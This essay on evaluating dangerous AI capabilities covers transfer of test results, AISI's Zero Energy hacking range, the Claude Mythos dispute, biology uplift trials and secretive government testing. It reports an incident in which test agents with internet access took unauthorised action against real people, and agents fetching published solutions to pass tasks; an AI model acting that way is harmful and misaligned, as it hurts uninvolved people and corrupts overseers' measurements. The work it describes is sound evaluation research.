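Conclusion: a result from one restricted asset is a poor guide to the others.

The experiments on protein models support premise 1, since withholding some virus families did far more damage than withholding others. But assets with different contents can help a model in the same way. For example, two agencies may hold lists of secret software flaws with no entries in common, and a model can use either list to avoid having to find a flaw itself.

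Premise 2 is right about the size of a gain but too strong about whether a gain is possible. If a model can read a list of flaws, choose the right one and build an attack around it, it can probably do the same with another list in a similar format. Some failures also carry over. If a model has a complete and accurate list and still cannot plan an attack, a less complete list is unlikely to help it more.

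Whether premise 3 is true depends partly on the holders. They could publish a description of an asset, such as its size, age, format and subject, without revealing its contents. Outsiders would still need results from many assets to learn which of these features predict the gain. Suppose three agencies measure gains of 5, 20 and 35 percentage points. If gains follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth asset runs from about −55 to +95 points, so the three results rule out almost nothing. With 20 measured assets and the same average and spread, the interval would still run from about −12 to +52 points.

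The conclusion therefore holds for the size of an asset gain, mainly because so few measurements exist. It is weaker for the kinds of gain that are possible. It also doesn't make the test less useful to the people who ran it. An agency that tests a model with its own archive, in the software its analysts use, doesn't need the result to hold for any other archive. It only has to repeat the test when the model, the software or the archive changes.

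### Reweighting a result

When testers know how the test and the target differ, they can often correct for the difference. They measure the success rate separately under each condition that matters, and then weight each rate by how common that condition is in the target:

P(target) = Σ w(c) × p(c)

Here p(c) is the success rate under condition c in the test, and w(c) is the share of the target's cases where c holds.

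Suppose a model breaks into 90% of machines that lack the latest security updates and 20% of machines that have them. In an even mix of the two, it succeeds 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of the time. In an organisation where nine in ten machines have the updates, it succeeds 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27% of the time. The success rate roughly halves because the mix of machines changed, even though the model and the attack are the same.

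The method works only if the success rate *within* each condition is the same in both places. A patched machine in the test has to be about as hard to break into as a patched machine in the target. If the organisation's patched machines also have better passwords, 20% is too high for them.

This calculation fails if the testers did not record the conditions. Suppose they report only that the model succeeded on 55% of machines, half of them patched. The success rates on unpatched and patched machines could be 90% and 20%, 100% and 10%, or 60% and 50%. In the organisation where nine in ten machines are patched, those pairs would give overall success rates of 27%, 19% and 51%. Across all possible pairs, the overall rate could be anywhere from 19% to 91%. Testers can avoid this problem with almost no extra work by keeping the result for each machine.

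The method also fails if the target contains a condition that nobody tested. Suppose 10% of an organisation's machines are unpatched, 60% are patched, and 30% are patched and watched by security staff, but the test included no watched machines. The tested types contribute 9 and 12 percentage points, for a total of 21%. The watched machines could add between 0 and 30 points, so the overall figure could be anywhere from 21% to 51%. Narrowing it to a single number would require guessing how effective the security staff are.

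Even when testers include a condition, they may run too few trials to measure it precisely. If the 20% comes from 2 successes on 10 patched machines, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. In a target where most machines are patched, that uncertain rate gets nearly all the weight, so the estimate of 27% has a range of about 11% to 59%, even if the 90% is exact.

Real targets differ in many ways at once. If the conditions interact, as the archive and the scaffold did in the earlier example, testers need a rate for each combination. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, so testers have to decide which few matter most.

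A reweighted average gives the success rate against a machine picked at random, but attackers do not pick at random. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on the one unpatched machine in a network of ten, and 20% of the time on each of the others. The average success rate is 27%. An attacker who can try all ten and needs only one has a chance of 1 − 0.1 × 0.8⁹, or about 99%, if the attempts are independent. They usually aren't fully independent, and each attempt adds to the risk of discovery, but the average can still badly understate what a patient attacker would achieve.

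### Zero Energy

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published one of the most thorough bespoke tests, which used a simulated network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test was meant to show whether models could find and exploit a way into a company network that experts had checked for weaknesses. In AISI's earlier simulations, including *The Last Ones*, the builders had planted a route for the model to find. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route.

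The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months, and AISI expected the network to stay difficult for much longer than it did. When AISI first used the network, two of the three OpenAI models it tested got through.

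| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that figure understandably appeared in headlines more than the median did. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen that behaviour in its simulations before.

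GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 runs, which shows that it has the capability in AISI's setup. The capability is also reliable there, since a model with a true success rate of only 78% would solve all 12 runs about 5% of the time. But every run used the same network. Estimating how many companies' networks the model could break into would require testing it on a sample of different networks.

### How Zero Energy differs from a real attack

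Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits that AISI disclosed, which do not all bias the results in the same direction.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on an estimate of real risk |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do |
| No security team watched the network or responded | Overstates success against a well-staffed organisation |
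| A mistake gave the models extra access to internal systems | Overstates success for an attacker starting from outside |
| The network was small, without cloud services or real users | Unclear, because there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate |
| The models had no internet access | Understates what an attacker with ordinary tools could do |
| AISI did not try every way to get more from the models | Understates what a better-equipped attacker could do |

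Safeguards matter most for customers of the public product. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can convert that percentage into a success rate on Zero Energy. An attacker can reword a request after a refusal, but a long attack also requires the model to keep cooperating for hours. The test without safeguards is more relevant for someone who steals the model, or for a customer with an approved version that refuses less.

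The lack of human defenders is a larger limitation. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was there to notice an intruder and shut it out, so the test did not measure whether a model could stay hidden. Irregular did test evasion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Astra succeeded on every task in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, while Sol succeeded on 94% and 85% respectively. The newer model seems to be much better at breaking in but hardly better at avoiding detection, so its lead could be much smaller on a closely watched network than it was on Zero Energy.

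Because the models mistakenly had internal access, they began roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a first foothold, though without login credentials. The result therefore applies most directly to attacks by a dishonest employee, or by a criminal who has already tricked someone into opening a malicious file. In the next version, AISI plans to test separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it. It could then weight the two success rates for organisations that face different mixes of attackers.

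GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, but AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The score therefore holds only for setups no stronger than the one tested.

### Two evaluators and one threshold

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI found that the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be correct, because the evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no common scale. AISI can say only that Zero Energy is significantly harder than *The Last Ones*, not by how much. But anyone who had used Irregular's result to predict AISI's would probably have been wrong. This is a reason not to assume that a model that fails in one bespoke setup will fail in another just because both are called "hardened".

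The difference matters because OpenAI uses the word in its own safety threshold. A model reaches the Critical level either by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, as already described, or by devising and carrying out a new attack strategy against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the Critical level. Zero Energy closely fits the second criterion because the models had only a general goal and found a route that nobody had planted. The first criterion concerns how widely the ability works, which a single simulated network cannot establish, however many times a model beats it. A threshold can thus depend on whether a model can do something at all, how often it succeeds, or both, and its wording determines how much transfer a developer has to prove.

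### What defenders made of it

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agency also urged them to revisit their risk assessments.

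This advice extends a result from one simulated network to every organisation in the country, but it doesn't depend on a precise success rate. Suppose a set of updates costs an organisation £10,000 and would prevent half of break-ins, each of which would cost it £1 million. The updates are worth buying if the yearly chance of a break-in is above 2%. The organisation only needs to judge whether its chance is above that threshold, and Zero Energy is a reason to raise its estimate.

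Zero Energy also supports the advice about exposure. Because of the extra internal access, it is weak evidence about how easily a model can get in from the internet. It is much stronger evidence about what happens after an attacker has a foothold, which gives organisations more reason to prevent one.

Evidence of harm lagged behind the test results, at least until the autumn. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published by The Record in September, reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Attackers may have lacked access to the strongest models, defenders may have fixed flaws in time, or attacks may have gone undetected. The report predates both the Zero Energy results and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expected AI-enabled attacks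 to grow because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

Real networks can also be easier to attack than Zero Energy. Martin writes that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. An attacker doesn't need a model that does original security research to get into a target like that.

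### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it judged the model's hacking ability too risky for general release. Anthropic said the model could find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits, and NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* relayed that it had already found thousands of serious flaws. Those results came from Anthropic's own searches, with its own software and budget. The dispute that followed was largely about whether they would hold in other setups, and outsiders wanted to know how much of the success was due to the model.

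*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Reports that a model "found and exploited" a flaw can blur the difference between these two skills. A large number of discoveries can come from a large search, so crediting them to the model requires knowing what other models would have found with the same effort.

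The security company AISLE tried to reproduce some of the discoveries with smaller models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, it took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and showed it to eight models. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured prominently.

This is good evidence that much cheaper models have part of the skill. But the test was far narrower than the original search, because somebody had already found the flaw and picked out the code. Suppose an operating system contains 100,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw. A small model always flags that flaw, but it also wrongly flags 5% of sound functions. It would score 100% in a test on the flawed function alone, but a search of the whole system would produce about 5,000 false alarms along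 with the one real discovery.

Defenders of the small models can reasonably reply that a scaffold can split a large program into pieces, show each piece to a cheap model and check every alarm by running the code. If the checks are good enough, false alarms would waste little besides computing time, and the difference between models would matter less than Anthropic's account suggests. But this is a claim about a complete system, so researchers can test it only by running that system on code whose flaws nobody has pointed out, rather than by showing a model the flawed function.

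The reproductions also were about detecting flaws, while Epoch AI saw the clearest jump in exploiting them. The critics' claim that small models recognise many of the same flaws is therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview did something new.

Outside the company, AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated attacks, which require both skills and many others. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that the first version of the model completed *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, a gap at least that large in the newer version's favour would occur about 18% of the time even if the two versions were equally capable. The newer version also completed *Cooling Tower*, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement.

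OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. This made it unlikely that the ability depended on something only Anthropic had. A commentary from the British defence institute RUSI drew the same conclusion from other companies' products and described a class of capability that was likely to spread. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a harder network than *The Last Ones*, which supported that conclusion. The early results from one company's restricted model were a good guide to whether other models would gain the capability, but a much poorer guide to how often attacks on real organisations would succeed.

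### Written tests and laboratory work in biology

Biology tests resemble the real danger less closely than hacking tests do. A hacking test can include most of the steps of a real attack, while a biology question set includes no laboratory work. Two studies from 2026 show what difference this makes, each by comparing novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used written and computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants with models were about four times as accurate as those without. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, they also outscored experts who had used only the internet.

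*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* moved the comparison into a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do five tasks with or without models. Together, the tasks resemble the process of building a virus from genetic material. Those judging the results did not know who was in which group.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
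| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, though the 95% interval was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62. Any gain in the laboratory was much smaller than the fourfold gain on written problems.

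A written answer is correct or incorrect when the participant hands it in, but in a laboratory someone can follow correct instructions and still contaminate a sample, misread a result or fail to notice that an earlier step went wrong. Laboratory work adds conditions that the written test never included, so the reweighting formula cannot account for them by changing the weights on the written scores.

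But the laboratory result is also hard to generalize from. About four people in one group and five in the other completed the core sequence, too few to detect a moderate effect. A trial of this size would miss a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, roughly seven times out of ten, though it would almost certainly detect a fivefold increase. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and people with little experience, so it does not show how much a current model would help a novice, or how much any model would help a trained biologist who has the manual skills and lacks only some knowledge. An expert with a restricted dataset differs even more from the trial's participants.

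Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a common way to measure such effects. Their *uplift ratio* is the performance of people with a model divided by the performance of people without it:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

The laboratory trial's figures give a U of about 0.8 for the core sequence and 1.2 for growing cells. If people without a model never succeed and people with one sometimes do, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. The ratio is easy to compare across studies, but it doesn't show the baseline. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a ratio of 5, but the second would enable far more people.

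They also recommend testing the model alone, as well as people with and without it. In the study of written problems, models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Testers who had measured only the models would have overestimated what those novices could do. Novices who learned to rely more on the models might close that gap on written questions, but someone would still have to do laboratory work by hand.

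Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to choose safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. Researchers would describe each task by a set of features, calculate how similar any two tasks are, and trust a substitute only if it predicts results on similar tasks that they can safely run. As an example of a standard, the substitute must explain more than 25% of the variation in held-out results. This would be a clear improvement on choosing substitutes by intuition, but a substitute that barely met the standard would leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Predicting results on the dangerous task from the safe ones would also still be an extrapolation, and it would be least reliable if the dangerous task contained a step with no safe equivalent.

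Large studies with human participants take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using the relationship between scores and uplift in earlier studies. This would work only while that relationship stayed the same. The contrast between the written and laboratory results suggests estimating it separately for each kind of work, but there are still very few laboratory studies to use.

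### Safer tests and realistic tests

Testers can make a hacking test more like a real attack by giving the model an attacker's tools, including internet access. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did this until the summer of 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems on 28 July. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, giving them access to the open internet and disabling some safety filters. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

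AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) announced that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI could then resume most of its testing. In the Zero Energy test, the models had no internet access.

An attacker can use the internet to read technical manuals, download tools, look up recently published flaws and search for leaked passwords. A model tested without internet access may fail at a task it could do with access, so its failure does not show that an attacker who has access would also fail. Success does carry over to such an attacker, who can always ignore the connection. The restriction hardly weakens the finding about the two Astra models, but it makes the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol harder to interpret,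 and it will matter more for future tests in which a strong model fails.

Cutting the internet connection also makes some results more accurate, because agents can no longer fetch published solutions, which they did in Liu and Han's early runs. Zero Energy was new and AISI had not published a solution, so cutting the connection probably improved accuracy only slightly there.

Testers can recover some of the lost realism by giving the model a stored copy of the useful parts of the internet, such as manuals, common software tools and databases of known flaws. They could plant invented passwords in the copy for the model to discover. The copy will always lack some things, such as the chance to ask another AI service for help or to deceive a real person. Testers could estimate how much these gaps matter by running low-risk tasks with and without a live connection. If the connection raises the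 success rate on those tasks from 30% to 45%, testers have some basis for adjusting their results on dangerous tasks upward, though the adjustment is less reliable the more the two sets of tasks differ.

Other precautions can change a result. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, covers tests of models with reduced or disabled safeguards. It recommends limiting the agent's permissions, using short-lived login credentials, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying on instructions to the model, or on the model's own safeguards, to contain it. These rules are sensible, but a credential that expires after an hour could interrupt a 15-hour attack, and testers might then record a failure that their own precautions caused. They can avoid this by renewing credentials automatically while a run is going as planned, and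 by marking any run that a safety control stopped as incomplete instead of failed.

None of this justifies going back to open access. In AISI's incident, agents took unauthorised action in about 8% of runs, and the people affected had not agreed to take part in a test. Testers cannot undo an attack on a stranger's computer, but if they use a less realistic setup, they can state what it leaves out and widen the safety margin for failures.

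## What can be learned from confidential and classified evaluations

AISI listed the ways Zero Energy differed from a real company's network, so readers could judge how far to trust the result. Many tests of dangerous capabilities come with no such list. The testers may be company staff, contractors under nondisclosure agreements or officials with security clearances, and outsiders may learn only that a test took place.

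### Secret tasks, secret assets and secret results

| What the testers keep secret | Usual reasons | What an outside reader can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | Attackers could learn from them, and developers could train models on them | Whether the test would have revealed a dangerous model |
| The assets the model could use | They are state secrets or trade secrets | Which actors the result applies to |
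| The results | They could show attackers what works, reveal what a government knows or hurt a company's business | Whether the model is any safer than it seemed before |

Keeping tasks secret harms outside readers the least, because testers can still publish the score and describe the test. AISI did this for Zero Energy without releasing the solution. NIST's new platform also withholds material, grading models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). But readers cannot check secret tasks for mistakes, such as an unintended shortcut or a grader that rejects correct answers.

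Secrecy about which assets a model could use during a test can make its score impossible to interpret. Suppose an agency reports that a model failed all of its hacking tasks. If the model could search the agency's list of undisclosed software flaws, the failure is good evidence about attackers who have only public data and are otherwise no better equipped. If the model had no access to the list, the failure is weak evidence of what the agency's own system can do. The agency could resolve the ambiguity by stating whether it connected a restricted asset, without describing it, but sometimes even the asset's existence is secret.

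When an evaluation's results are secret, readers may try to infer them from what the developer does next. The model's release is evidence of a good result only if a bad one would have stopped it.

### How much a clean result proves

A *clean result* means that the testers found no dangerous capability. How reassuring it is depends on how many dangerous models the test would catch. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model is dangerous, and s the share of dangerous models that the test catches. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result is:

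P(dangerous | clean) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 30%. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous ones misses 60, so 60 of the 760 models with clean results are dangerous, or about 8%. A test that catches 40% misses 180, so 180 of the 880 models with clean results are dangerous, or about 20%.

A reader who hears only that the result was clean can't tell whether the chance is 8% or 20%. If a government would accept a 10% risk, the decision depends on which test its officials ran. Someone who thinks the two tests are equally likely could estimate about 15%, but that number depends on a guess about the testers. Someone who knows nothing about the test can conclude only that the chance is between 0 and 30%.

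The quality of the test matters less when the result is positive. Suppose both tests also wrongly flag 5% of safe models. After a positive result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 87% with the better test and 77% with the worse one. Most people would take precautions in either case.

Testers can estimate s, the share of capable models that the test catches, without releasing any tasks. They would run the test on models known to have the ability, such as models that researchers trained to have it. If the test catches 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 44% to 97%. The chance of danger after a clean result would then still range from about 1% to 19%. The estimate also applies only to a particular threat model, so a test that catches most models that could help a lone hacker may miss many that could help a ministry with secret records.

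### The US testing centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on classified testing in May 2026, bringing the number of participating developers to five. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier. NIST (2026) states that evaluators from across the government may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which had members from more than 10 agencies by May. These include the Energy Department, which has nuclear expertise, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which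 specialises in signals intelligence and computer security. The task force is therefore well placed to organise tests with restricted assets, although membership doesn't show that any agency has contributed such assets.

A month later, the centre stopped publishing its findings. Gizmodo, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who told it to stop. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish again, on the grounds that its research helps developers of models and benchmarks.

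ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre was still not publishing. Former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

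Critics fear that officials will alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true, but the critics' concern matters more while the results are secret. Unless testers publish their methods and scores, outsiders can't check them for signs of political pressure and have to rely on the testers' independence.

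### The White House's classified review

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate review of AI models' hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

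The review is voluntary, and the order rules out a mandatory licensing system. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that the government can put pressure on companies through contracts, research funding and export controls. When a company releases a model after a review, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government found nothing or found something and failed to persuade the company to wait.

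The White House finished its framework for voluntary AI safety tests in August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that an official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know who would decide that a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

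The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

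Because of this secrecy, Campus Technology notes, customers won't know which tests the government ran, what counted as passing or how one model compares with another. Even a published "pass" would be hard to use, because they wouldn't know s or the level of danger the test was meant to detect.

The framework also reportedly excludes open-weight models. Testing before release matters more for these models because nobody can withdraw them, although one argument for the exclusion is that developers can act on test findings more easily with hosted models. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months. If that lag holds, an ability that the review finds in a closed model could appear within a year in an open-weight model that the framework doesn't cover. Agencies could still download and test that model without the developer's permission, but only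 after its public release.

A government can also act on evidence it keeps secret. In June, the White House told Anthropic to shut off its new model Claude Fable 5. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that officials worried users could get around the model's safeguards, but that few specifics were known. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether officials had found a new capability or a new way around the safeguards. The distinction matters to other developers because a gain in capability might also affect their models, while a weakness in one company's filters might not.

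### Britain's early access to new models

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a new model to the institute.

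The White House soon reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days. They point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill.

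AISI could still have tested the released products as an ordinary customer, but only with their safeguards switched on. The US centre had also stopped publishing by the time of the dispute. For those 17 days, outsiders could expect little public evidence about the new models from either government's early testing.

### What the testers have published

Governments have published results from early tests before. In late 2024, the American and British institutes released joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The US centre later published work on Chinese models and found that DeepSeek's model did worse than its rivals in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, as Nextgov reported. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, praised the centre's public research on security weaknesses. Because DeepSeek's model is open-weight, outside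 researchers can run their own tests and compare the results, which they can't do with an unreleased American model.

Tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks are much more secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began them in 2024. Its specialists can compare a model's answers with classified information that most of the company's staff aren't allowed to see. According to documents released with its 2025 models, Anthropic doesn't publish the results and receives only high-level metrics and guidance from the agency, so it also has to trust a summary.

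In August 2025, Anthropic published an account of a classifier it had built with the NNSA and national laboratories to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear energy and medicine. NNSA experts wrote a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used the list to build the classifier. In a test on artificial prompts, the classifier caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms.

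Those figures measure the filter and would be the same whether or not Claude could help anyone build a weapon. They also come from a small test. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 150 harmless prompts could still raise them on as many as 2% of harmless conversations, or 20,000 in every million.

Experts can turn some secret knowledge into guidance that people without clearance can apply. Other agencies could do the same for biology or hacking. But the experts had to leave out any warning sign that would reveal a secret, so the classifier may be weakest on the subjects those signs cover. Nobody outside the agency can check how much weaker it is there.

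### Graded access for evaluators

One way to improve secret tests is to give outside evaluators more access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
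| AL2 | See some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | See everything inside the model and fine-tune it | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 matches what the Code calls best practice, which shows how little access evaluators usually get. Evaluators also get little time. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. The White House's 30 days would be much better if evaluators got all of them.

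More access should raise s, the share of dangerous models that a test catches. In the earlier example, if fine-tuning raised s from 40% to 80%, the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous would fall from 20% to 8%. Longer tests can also reduce false alarms, because evaluators have time to repeat and debug their work.

Companies worry about misuse and leaks. An evaluator could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. Evaluators could also work through an interface that lets them study the model without copying it. These measures seem adequate for most commercial secrets, although they take up staff time.

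Graded access has two limits here. An evaluator with full access can still be forbidden to publish, so the public may learn no more than before. A developer can give access only to its own model, so measuring an asset gain also requires the cooperation of whoever holds the asset.

### Reporting standards

Testers could also report more about how they ran a test. STREAM, a standard that researchers published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. It covers what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result affected decisions. Even for a classified test, officials could usually publish:

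- how many tasks there were, and how many attempts and tokens the model had for each
- whether the model's safeguards were on or off
- whether the model could use a restricted asset
- how well people did on the same tasks
- how many models known to have the ability the test caught

None of this reveals a task or a secret fact, and the last item gives readers an estimate of s. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) found that recent reports from large developers leave out much of the basic context. They give little information about why the developers chose certain benchmarks or whether they ran others without reporting them.

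A reporting standard helps only if the reports are honest and complete. Outsiders have few ways to check this when a test is secret, so a standard works best when a cleared auditor can compare the public report with the full record.

### Registering methods in advance

Testers can also mislead readers by choosing which results to report. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous, as before, and that a developer runs three independent tests, each of which catches 60% of dangerous models. If the developer must report all three results and all are clean, the chance that its model is dangerous is about 3%. If it may hide the failures and publish one clean result, 235 of the 300 dangerous models will have a clean result to publish, and the chance that a model with such a report is dangerous rises to 25%. With only one test, the chance after a clean result would be 15%.

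Carro and colleagues propose that evaluators register their goals, methods and analysis plan before they start, then explain any changes. Many countries require something similar for drug trials, where companies also have reasons to hide bad results. Registration would be especially useful when re-testing a model, because evaluators who have seen an earlier score may be tempted to adjust the method.

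Testers who can't publish a classified plan can still put its *cryptographic hash* on a public register. The hash is a short string that a computer calculates from the document, and it no longer matches if anyone later changes a word. Nobody can feasibly recover the plan from the hash, provided that the testers add a long random number to the document first. A cleared inspector can later check that the testers followed the plan. The register also has to show how many plans each team lodged and what became of them, so that testers can't register ten plans and disclose only one.

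Registering a test plan shouldn't prevent testers from following up on surprises. If a model finds an unplanned route through a network, the testers should investigate it and report it as an addition to the plan. Registration limits selective reporting, but readers can't tell from it how strong the test is, because a registered plan can still describe a weak test.

### Public stand-ins for secret tasks

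An agency could publish a set of harmless tasks that predicts how models score on its secret tasks. It would run the same models on both sets and report how closely the scores agree. Anyone could then run the public tasks on a new model or scaffold to estimate roughly how it would score on the secret ones.

DualChem is a benchmark to help government agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale published it in October, so some work linked to the centre still reaches the public. A cleared team might be able to calibrate DualChem by running models on it and on a classified set of chemistry tasks.

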